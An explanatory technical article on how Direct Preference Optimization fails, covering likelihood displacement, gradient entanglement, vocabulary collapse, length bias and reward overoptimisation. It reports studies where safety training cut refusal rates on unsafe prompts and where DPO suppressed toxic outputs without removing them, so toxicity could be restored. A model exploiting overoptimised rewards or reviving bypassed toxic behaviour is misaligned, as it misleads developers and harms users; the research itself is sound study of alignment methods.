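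As a practical compromise, Shirali and colleagues suggest training one reward model for each type of labeller, averaging the models' scores, relabelling the pairs and then running DPO. This uses all the data and still avoids reinforcement learning. But the developer has to know each labeller's type and train several reward models, which DPO was designed to eliminate.

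## Why can training make the preferred response less likely?

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, and the margin can widen while both responses lose probability. In the training pair from earlier, the preferred response gained log-probability and the rejected one lost it, which gave a margin of 0.7. The same margin can also come about like this:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
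| Log-probability under the reference model | −42 | −50 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −45 | −60 |
| Change | −3 | −10 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | −0.3 | −1.0 |

The margin is −0.3 − (−1.0), or 0.7, and the loss is 0.40, as before. But the preferred response is now about 20 times less likely than when training began.

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as DPO's usual behaviour, in which the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability but the rejected one loses more.

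Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, point out that training can also make both responses more likely, as long as the preferred one's probability rises faster. This is a problem in safety training, where the aim may be to make the rejected response less likely.

### Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities for all possible responses add up to 1, so when the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses gain the probability they lose. A log-probability of −42 is a probability of about 6 × 10<sup>−19</sup>, so the model would almost never have written that exact text anyway. The fall matters because the same update changes the probabilities of similar texts. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that paraphrases of the preferred responses also became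 less likely during DPO, even though the paraphrases were not in the training data.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse. DPO has improved many models despite displacement, which suggests to them that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following.

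Sometimes the preferred response should lose probability. In the three-answer example, A had a positive reward and still became less likely under the optimal policy, because B was better. A preferred response was only judged better than one alternative, and both may be poor. For Yuan and colleagues, whether its probability should fall depends on where the data came from. If the preferred responses are a stronger model's answers or human solutions to mathematics problems, their probability should rise, or at least not fall. If both responses came from a model that was still in training, it is unclear whether the preferred one should become more or less likely.

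### Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never"

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples or long responses, or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether it would occur without these factors.

Each of their prompts contained a statement, and the model had to answer with one token whether it agreed. They briefly fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

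| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Opposed or less agreeing tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

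When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the preferred token went mainly to variants of it, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B was therefore mostly harmless. When the two tokens had similar meanings, some of the lost probability went to tokens that meant the opposite of the preferred one. The results were similar without supervised fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO, so neither the fine-tuning stage nor DPO's loss can be the whole cause.

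The explanation lies in how a language model calculates its probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, called its unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product of these two lists, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function then converts all the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, with higher logits giving higher probabilities.

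Suppose that these lists had only two entries, one for how negative a word is and one for how emphatic. "No" might be (1, 0), "Never" (2, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). To widen the margin, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, −1). A move of exactly that size has these effects:

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
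|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 1) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires. But the direction from "Never" to "No" points towards less negative words, and "Yes" lies further along it. Real unembeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries without such neat meanings, and training changes them too. Still, researchers have often found that directions in the space of unembeddings correspond to meanings.

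Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one-token responses. The preferred token's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_w, W_l\rangle \;+\; \sum_{z\,\neq\, y_w,\,y_l} \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle$$

Here $W_w$, $W_l$ and $W_z$ are the unembeddings of the preferred token, the rejected token and any other token, and angle brackets denote the inner product. The first term is large when the preferred and rejected tokens are alike. The sum is large when the unembeddings of likely tokens, such as "Yes", point in the direction of the update.

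### Measuring similarity with CHES

With longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well, because the model produces a new one at every position. Razin and colleagues therefore derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, which scores how alike two responses are to the model that will train on them:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The score is $H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$, and a higher score predicts more displacement. If $H_w$ is (3, 1) and $H_l$ is (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If $H_l$ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. The formula simplifies a theorem by setting all of its coefficients to 1. The stated justification is that most of the coefficients were positive when measured.

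To test the score, they ranked all pairs in UltraFeedback, took five groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and ran DPO separately on each. The higher a group's CHES score, the more log-probability its preferred responses lost, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred responses gained log-probability. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. The other compared only the last hidden embeddings of the two responses.

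CHES has a length bias. Almost all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected response raises the score by having more positions. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version to select training data.

### How safety training reduced refusals

They then looked for the same effect in a realistic task. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Another model classified each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was always preferred to a response that complied. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one.

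DPO had the opposite of the intended effect:

| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on unseen prompts were similar. The trade-off with helpfulness that is common in safety training cannot explain the result, because the pairs rewarded only refusal.

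Because the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, much like the pair "No" and "Never". Such a pair gives the model very little information about whether to refuse. Training makes the dispreferred refusal less likely, and the preferred refusal has such similar hidden embeddings that it becomes less likely too. The lost probability went to responses that complied with the requests.

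This account is incomplete. When Razin and colleagues trained on only the pairs in which both responses complied, refusals again became rarer. They should have become more frequent if displacement simply moved probability away from what the two responses had in common. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that, outside simple cases, it is difficult to predict which responses will gain probability.

The result applies most directly to developers who continue safety training on a model that is already fairly safe. A pair of refusals is close to a tie, and adding ties to plain DPO also made translations and summaries worse, as the previous section described. DPO on SORRY-Bench's own human-labelled responses, which came from a variety of models, did not cause displacement or reduce refusals.

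### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland explain displacement by what happens when training pushes down a token that was unlikely to begin with. A gradient step that lowers a token's log-probability raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. The table shows one such step against token C, of size 1, for a model whose logits can move freely:

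| Token | C unlikely: before | After | C likely: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| C (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

When C is unlikely, pushing it down also lowers B, even though the step doesn't target B. The probability that B and C lose goes to A, which was already dominant. When C is likely, A and B both gain probability. Ren and Sutherland call the first outcome the squeezing effect. They prove for simple models that the rejected token always falls and the most likely other token always rises, and they find that the rest tend to fall when the distribution is sharply peaked.

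The table leaves out the push that raises the preferred token's probability. If B were the preferred token and followed exactly the same text as C, the two pushes would cancel for A, and B would become more likely. Once the two responses diverge, the pushes apply after different texts, so they no longer cancel exactly.

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in real models by training several, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred responses. They also measured the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a bigger increase than supervised fine-tuning had produced for the preferred responses themselves (−130 to −90). A model with such a peaked distribution tends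 to repeat phrases, because it keeps generating the same highly likely continuations. Eight passes is a lot for DPO, so the effect should be smaller in a normal run.

The squeezing effect partly explains why on-policy data helps. Responses that a model has just written are likely under that model, so the rejected responses that training pushes down were likely to begin with. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, likewise attributes squeezing to rejected responses that are already too unlikely to be useful, rather than to preference training itself. On-policy data does not fully prevent the problem, since the refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment came from the model being trained.

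Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to include the rejected responses in the supervised fine-tuning, which makes them more likely before DPO starts. At that point the model was slightly worse than a normally fine-tuned one, winning 47% of comparisons with it. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six passes, its win rates fell to 67% and 54%.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the push against the rejected response grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which calculates each gradient at slightly shifted parameters, can damp this growth. In their tests on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it made the preferred responses more likely and stopped the model's most confident response from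 gaining probability. They report that shifting only the output layer, which adds almost no computation, improved DPO on several benchmarks.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues start from the two pushes in DPO's gradient, up for the preferred response and down for the rejected one. Since both responses depend on the same parameters, each push also affects the other response. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For a small step, the changes are approximately

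$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where C is the step size multiplied by β and the pair's weight. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how much the two gradients overlap.

Suppose $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ is 4 and $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ is 9. If the overlap is 3, the preferred response changes by +1 and the rejected one by −6, in units of C. If the overlap is 5, the changes are −1 and −4, so both responses become less likely. The margin grows in both cases. If the preferred response had the larger gradient, a strong overlap could make both responses more likely instead. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, which would explain why both usually become less likely.

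Much of the overlap comes from words the two responses share. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the preferred response. When each response was a single word ("Positive" or "Negative"), the preferred response became more likely. When both responses also included the word "sentiment" after the label, the preferred response became less likely, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

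In the last case, training raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". The two contexts are so similar that the updates interfere. If the shared word was more predictable after the preferred label, as the analysis assumes, the downward update is stronger. The preferred label still becomes more likely, but each shared word after it becomes slightly less likely, and over a long ending these losses add up to more than the label gained.

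This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' finding that edit distance does not predict displacement. But the pairs in the tweet experiment differed by only one word, while two UltraFeedback responses usually differ throughout, so edit distance is less informative about how the model represents them. The two theories agree closely: CHES has the same form as the condition for the preferred response to become less likely, but uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients.

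Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the preferred and rejected responses in ordinary data share many tokens. In Anthropic's dialogue dataset, 69 distinct tokens, out of a vocabulary of many thousands, made up 55% of all response tokens and 86% of the tokens shared within pairs. These are mostly words like "the" and "of", punctuation and formatting. A reward model given only these tokens agreed with the human labels 52% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 68% for the full responses.

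Saini and colleagues removed the most frequent tokens from DPO's score but left them in the text the model reads. The gradients for the preferred and rejected responses then overlapped less at every checkpoint they measured. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 49.7% to 52.8%. They do not claim to have eliminated entanglement, because shared parameters still connect the remaining tokens in the two responses.

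### Repairs to the loss

Under the entanglement equations, a stronger upward push on the preferred response could keep it from becoming less likely. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that all losses based on the two log-probabilities push in the same two directions and differ only in how strong each push is. DPO always makes the two pushes equally strong. In the example with an overlap of 5, the preferred response rises and the rejected one falls only if the upward push is between 1.25 and 1.8 times as strong as the downward one. At 1.5 times, the preferred response changes by +1 and the rejected one by −1.5.

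They call this range the disentanglement band. The band moves as the gradients change, so any fixed ratio can end up outside it. Their method, reward calibration, therefore adjusts the two pushes during training to keep the ratio inside the band. It works with many existing losses and improved benchmark results in several settings.

**An added supervised term** is a simpler way to push up the preferred response's probability. It adds $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ to the loss, so the policy also imitates the preferred response, and λ sets how strongly. On Reddit summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that all four of the losses they tried with some such term raised the preferred responses' log-probability, whereas plain DPO lowered it. In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop in refusals. But imitation helps only if the preferred responses are worth imitating.

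**DPO-Positive**, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a penalty only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. With m as the margin, Yuan and colleagues give the loss in a form equivalent to

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m - \lambda\max\big(0,\; \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

In the table that opens this section, the log-probability of the preferred response has fallen by 3. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 1.5, which lowers the margin from 0.7 to −0.8 and raises the loss from 0.40 to 1.17. The pair in which the preferred response gained keeps its loss of 0.40. The penalty discourages displacement but does not rule it out. If the log-probability of the rejected response fell by another 15, from −60 to −75, the loss would return to 0.40 with the preferred response still at −45.

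**Cal-DPO** (2024) gives the implicit rewards a fixed scale by adding a term that pulls each response's log-ratio towards its true reward divided by β. With a reward of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the preferred response's log-probability should end up 2 higher than under the reference model, so the added term penalises a fall of 3. But preference labels give only the differences between rewards, so the absolute values must come from another source. Cal-DPO's target also omits the log Z that the exact RLHF optimum subtracts from each log-ratio, so it raises some responses that the optimum would lower. Lambert counts Cal-DPO among the simple methods that reduce displacement, and adds that displacement's exact practical impact is not well known.

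Two other papers from 2026 also change what the loss controls. Im and colleagues add a term designed to keep the pair's total probability constant, so that any probability the rejected response loses goes to the preferred one rather than to a third response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures of drift, chosen to make the resulting loss resist displacement.

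### Removing similar pairs

The alternative is to change the data and keep the loss the same. For the refusal task, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, most of which contrasted a refusal with a response that complied. Plain DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate more than adding the supervised term did on the full dataset.

That is the strongest result for any repair in a case where displacement did clear harm, but filtering worked only when it removed at least 85% of the pairs. When more were kept, refusals fell again. Losing that much data may be acceptable if most of the pairs are near-duplicates, but in a general dataset, many similar pairs contain useful distinctions, such as that between a correct calculation and the same calculation with one error. For refusals, a developer could probably get much of the benefit by just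 discarding pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply, since these tended to have the highest scores.

### Vocabulary collapse

Most of these repairs are meant to keep the preferred response likely, but a model can break down in other ways. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes a general fall in the probability of both responses from two other effects, the build-up of probability on a few confident outputs and the extreme suppression of responses that were already unlikely. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) consider displacement harmless in itself and study the extreme case where most of the lost probability goes to a single token, which the model then repeats endlessly.

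Their main experiments use a relative of DPO that ranks four responses at once, scores each by its average log-probability per token, and has no reference model. They used it to train Llama-2-7B on lists of driving decisions. After 504 steps, the model put the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists. It had also moved 89% of the lost probability to the meaningless token "textt", and 96% of its samples were degenerate. Fourteen of the 17 base models they tested collapsed in some similar way.

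Squeezing favours tokens that were likely from the start, but "textt" began far down the model's ranking. Li and colleagues trace its rise to a shift in the final hidden embeddings that is nearly the same across positions, prompts and both kinds of response. In the four collapsed models where they measured it, the shift lowered both responses' log-probabilities by between 15 and 65 per token but changed the margin by less than 3, so the loss did little to limit it. The shift also raises the logits of tokens whose unembeddings point in the same direction, until one of them overtakes all other tokens.

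The evidence that the shift causes the collapse is good. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, but adding random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the logits from a collapsed model reduced degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

Standard DPO did not collapse, even with three times the usual training on UltraFeedback. No single token gained more than about 4% of the lost probability, and a reward model scored the trained model's samples higher than the base model's for about two-thirds of prompts. DPO avoids collapse because it uses the whole response's log-probability, not because it has a reference model. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse. By Li and colleagues' estimate, DPO largely stops pushing the two responses apart once they differ by about 0.3 per token, because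 that adds up to a large margin over a typical response of 182 tokens. Their per-token loss keeps pushing until the difference is about 42 per token. SimPO, a popular variant that also averages over tokens, stops at about 2.4. SimPO collapsed only when they trained all of the model's parameters for three times as long as usual, starting from a base model without supervised fine-tuning.

Fixes for displacement did not stop this kind of collapse. Li and colleagues tested a supervised term, DPO-Positive and the method of Im and colleagues on the driving data, with three times the usual training. With each method, between 71% and 81% of the lost probability still went to one rare token. However, only 2% of samples were degenerate with the supervised term, compared with 24% with DPO-Positive.

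Li and colleagues instead excluded the shared shift from the loss and penalised it directly, while keeping the supervised term. In all four models they treated, no rare token took over, and ranking accuracy barely fell. A developer can also measure the shift by comparing the hidden embeddings of two checkpoints. In seven of nine models, the token that later took over was already among the eight tokens that the shift raised most, sometimes up to 1,200 steps before the collapse.

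## Does a lower loss mean that the model behaves as people wanted?

DPO's loss measures how well a model's implicit rewards fit people's choices between the answers in a dataset, but people care about the quality of the new answers that the model writes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested how closely the two are related. They trained many summarisation models and measured each one's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those in the dataset. With DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward put in the right order predicted the win rate well. With IPO, models that ordered more pairs correctly won slightly more often, but only because larger models fit the labels better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, the relationship disappeared.

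### Overoptimisation without a reward model

These were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO or SLiC's loss, at seven values of β for each loss. As KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a low β, most runs of the largest model did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse.

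The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference model for a given β and began to overoptimise almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did, as expected from its finite target, and the largest IPO model showed little or no overoptimisation. The team saw similar curves with Gemma 2 2B and with Anthropic's dialogue data, but did not have the computing power to test larger models.

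RLHF has the same fault. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. Its labels trained a second reward model, the policy trained against that second model, and the researchers tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

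The constants a and b depend on the size of the second reward model and its dataset. If a is 2 and b is 1, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and returns to its starting value at about 55.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues replaced the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the same formula fit DPO well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the match is only weak evidence for the formula. It also does not show that the two methods fail for the same reason.

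In RLHF, the policy searches for answers and sometimes finds ones that the reward model overrates. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward still covers every possible answer, including the vast majority that nobody has rated. An error in an answer's implicit reward makes its probability wrong directly, without any search. With β at 0.1, an unseen answer whose implicit reward is too high by 1 is about 22,000 times too likely.

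The loss does little to prevent such errors because of the coverage problem: a policy can have a low loss and still give a lot of probability to answers outside the dataset. To test whether training produces such policies, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small network on a single pair of sequences, each made by choosing one of three options at every step. Training with DPO, IPO or SLiC's loss moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

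Quality probably rises at first because the easiest ways to widen the margins, such as covering the main points of a post, also improve new summaries. Widening the margins further probably requires bigger changes, whose side effects the loss doesn't measure.

Likelihood displacement follows the same curve. The reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so those answers resemble its own output. Their average log-ratio is therefore roughly the negative of the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, measured on the reference model's outputs. This average has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In the summarisation runs, summaries were better when it fell moderately and worse when it fell a lot.

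Overoptimisation still occurs in newer models. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, ran DPO on Llama-3.1 with several values of β, and answer quality collapsed at β = 0.01. They also found that changing β did not predictably control the drift from the reference model, whereas in the Pythia experiments it clearly affected the final KL divergence.

### How a small preference for length becomes a large one

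People tend to prefer slightly longer answers. In Anthropic's dialogue dataset, preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on each dataset with DPO, and the resulting models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

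Some of this amplification follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which divides the reward by β before exponentiating it. If people's choices imply a reward of 0.01 for every extra token, an answer that is 4 tokens longer but otherwise equal should win only 51% of comparisons. But with β at 0.1, 50 extra tokens multiply the odds of the model giving the longer answer rather than an otherwise equal shorter one by about 150. A lower β strengthens the effect, and Park and colleagues found that models trained with a lower β wrote longer answers.

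The rest comes from extrapolation. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the trained model wrote. The dataset contains few answers as long as these, so the training pairs rarely penalised excessive length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found that the implicit rewards of smaller models depended far more on length than those of larger models. They suspect that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features of the data.

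Park and colleagues' remedy starts from RLHF's objective. They subtract α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and α sets the size of the penalty, and then repeat DPO's derivation. Solving for the reward behind people's choices now gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

Z cancels between the two answers as before, but the length term does not. With m as the margin, the loss for one pair becomes

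$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

If the preferred answer is longer, its length accounts for part of the labeller's choice, so the model has less to learn from the pair. The training pair with a margin of 0.7 has a weight of 0.33 in plain DPO. With α at 0.01, the weight falls to 0.23 if the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one. If it is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.45, so the model learns more from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer.

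The penalty brought average lengths close to those of the supervised fine-tuned model. At a given β, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose slightly for dialogue and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. When Park and colleagues compared models that wrote answers of similar length, the penalised ones had win rates almost 20% higher for dialogue and 15% higher for summaries. Plain DPO needed a high β to produce answers that short, and the high β also kept it from improving much in other ways.

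These figures probably understate the benefit, because GPT-4 favours long answers too. Park and colleagues cite a study in which the win rates GPT-4 gave to 13-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. This bias may also explain why DPO seems to finish learning so early. In the dialogue experiment, plain DPO nearly doubled its answer length within the first tenth of the data and reached its best win rate there. The penalised model improved steadily over two full passes through the data. It ended with a higher win rate than plain DPO, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

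DPO can overdo more than length. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added the penalty to their 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation runs, the models still overoptimised, possibly more than before. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the loss calculates likelihood so that length has less influence. It reports answers 10% to 40% shorter and better performance, especially at reasoning. Some other DPO variants divide each answer's log-probability by its length.

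RLHF has the same problem with length. Its reward model learns from the same slightly biased labels and then scores answers longer than any it was trained on. Models trained with RLHF also lengthen their answers by much more than the length difference in the data would suggest. Developers can apply a similar correction when they train the reward model.

### The model may still find the worse answer more likely

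One might expect a model trained on preferences to give the better answer in each pair a higher probability than the worse one. DPO's loss rewards a change in that direction, which may not be enough to reverse the original order. Suppose that the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −50 | −42 |
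| Log-probability under the policy | −48 | −47 |
| Change | +2 | −5 |

With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.7 and the loss is 0.40, the same as in the original training pair. The preferred answer has the higher implicit reward, but the policy is still almost three times as likely to generate the rejected one.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives how low the loss must be for the policy to rank a pair correctly. It must be at most −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus that for the preferred one. In the table, c is 8 and the threshold is 0.37. If c were 50, the loss would have to fall below 0.007.

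The DPO loss can fall while the model corrects few of the pairs it ranks wrongly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues ran DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B. When the Pythia model reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it originally ranked wrongly. Most of the drop in loss came from widening the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

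The same team measured the ranking accuracy of publicly released models, meaning the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several labels per pair, the four models they tested scored between 40% and 42%, which is worse than guessing. Length partly explains this, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability and people tend to prefer longer answers. Ranking answers by average log-probability per token instead raised the scores to 53% or 54%. Llama 2 Chat, trained with RLHF, did no better than the two DPO models, Zephyr and Tülu 2, so low ranking accuracy isn't peculiar to DPO.

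Even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. At the optimum that DPO and RLHF share, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where p is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. For the pair in the table, if 73% of people prefer the first answer, the optimal policy makes it about 7 times as likely as the second. If only 60% do, the second answer remains about 50 times as likely.

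Such cases are too rare to explain the low scores. Chen, Malladi and colleagues calculated that, for the four models on AlpacaFarm, a perfectly trained policy would usually rank between 93% and 99% of the pairs correctly. Real training stops far short of that optimum, so many pairs stay wrongly ranked, but the policy also avoids the extreme probabilities that unanimous labels would produce.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and one of their experiments shows why. They followed a Pythia-2.8B model through one pass of DPO, measuring its ranking accuracy and its win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its answers. Both rose at first, but as the parameters moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling then, so the usual check for overfitting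 would not have caught the decline in win rate.

They then trained versions of DPO in which the reference model had more or less influence than usual. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when its influence was strong. They guess that widening the margins when the model is far from the reference model damages the writing ability acquired in its original training.

### Scoring unfamiliar answers

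The implicit reward can also serve as a reward model, for instance to label new pairs in iterative DPO. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared it with separate reward models trained on the same data. They trained Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and Mistral-7B on one of three preference datasets at a time, then tested them on that dataset and five others.

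On the familiar dataset, the separate reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the experiments, effectively a tie. On the unfamiliar datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, but the gaps were modest. Across the unfamiliar settings, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

A further test looked at new prompts and new answers separately. For new prompts, Gemma-2B was trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and then used to judge summaries of news articles. For new answers, it was trained on UltraFeedback and then used to judge answers that Llama 3 models had written to prompts from the same source. The implicit reward did worse than the separate reward model in both cases.

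The difference matters when a developer uses these scores for further training. Lin and colleagues started with a version of Gemma-2B that beat GPT-4 in 5.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, after correction for length. One round of DPO raised this to 10.1%. Two more rounds on newly generated answers raised it to 13.9% with labels from a separate reward model, and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

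*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) treats weaker generalisation as a trade-off for DPO's simplicity and rates RLHF's generalisation as strong. This overstates RLHF's generalisation, since the separate reward models also became less accurate on unfamiliar data, though by a smaller amount. DPO's larger drop in accuracy also doesn't imply that a DPO model writes worse answers to unfamiliar prompts. In the original DPO experiments, the DPO summarisation model transferred to news articles better than the PPO model did.

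### What happens to toxic behaviour

A model that stops producing toxic text may still be able to produce it. To test this, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internals of GPT-2 medium before and after DPO. They focused on the artificial neurons in each layer, which gradually build up the model's representation of the text. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to this representation, scaled by the neuron's activation on the current text.

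The team first trained a simple classifier on 561,808 online comments to find the direction in the model's representation that separates toxic from harmless text. They then picked the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest to that direction. Many of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely.

To train GPT-2 with DPO, researchers built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, GPT-2's ordinary continuation was preferred and a continuation deliberately steered towards toxicity was rejected. Training needed only about 6,000 of them. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

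DPO had left the toxic vectors and all the model's other parameters almost unchanged, but the corresponding neurons activated less. Lee and colleagues concluded that many tiny changes across the layers had shifted the model's representation of the text away from the region that activates these neurons. DPO had bypassed the toxic behaviour without removing it, and the researchers brought it back.

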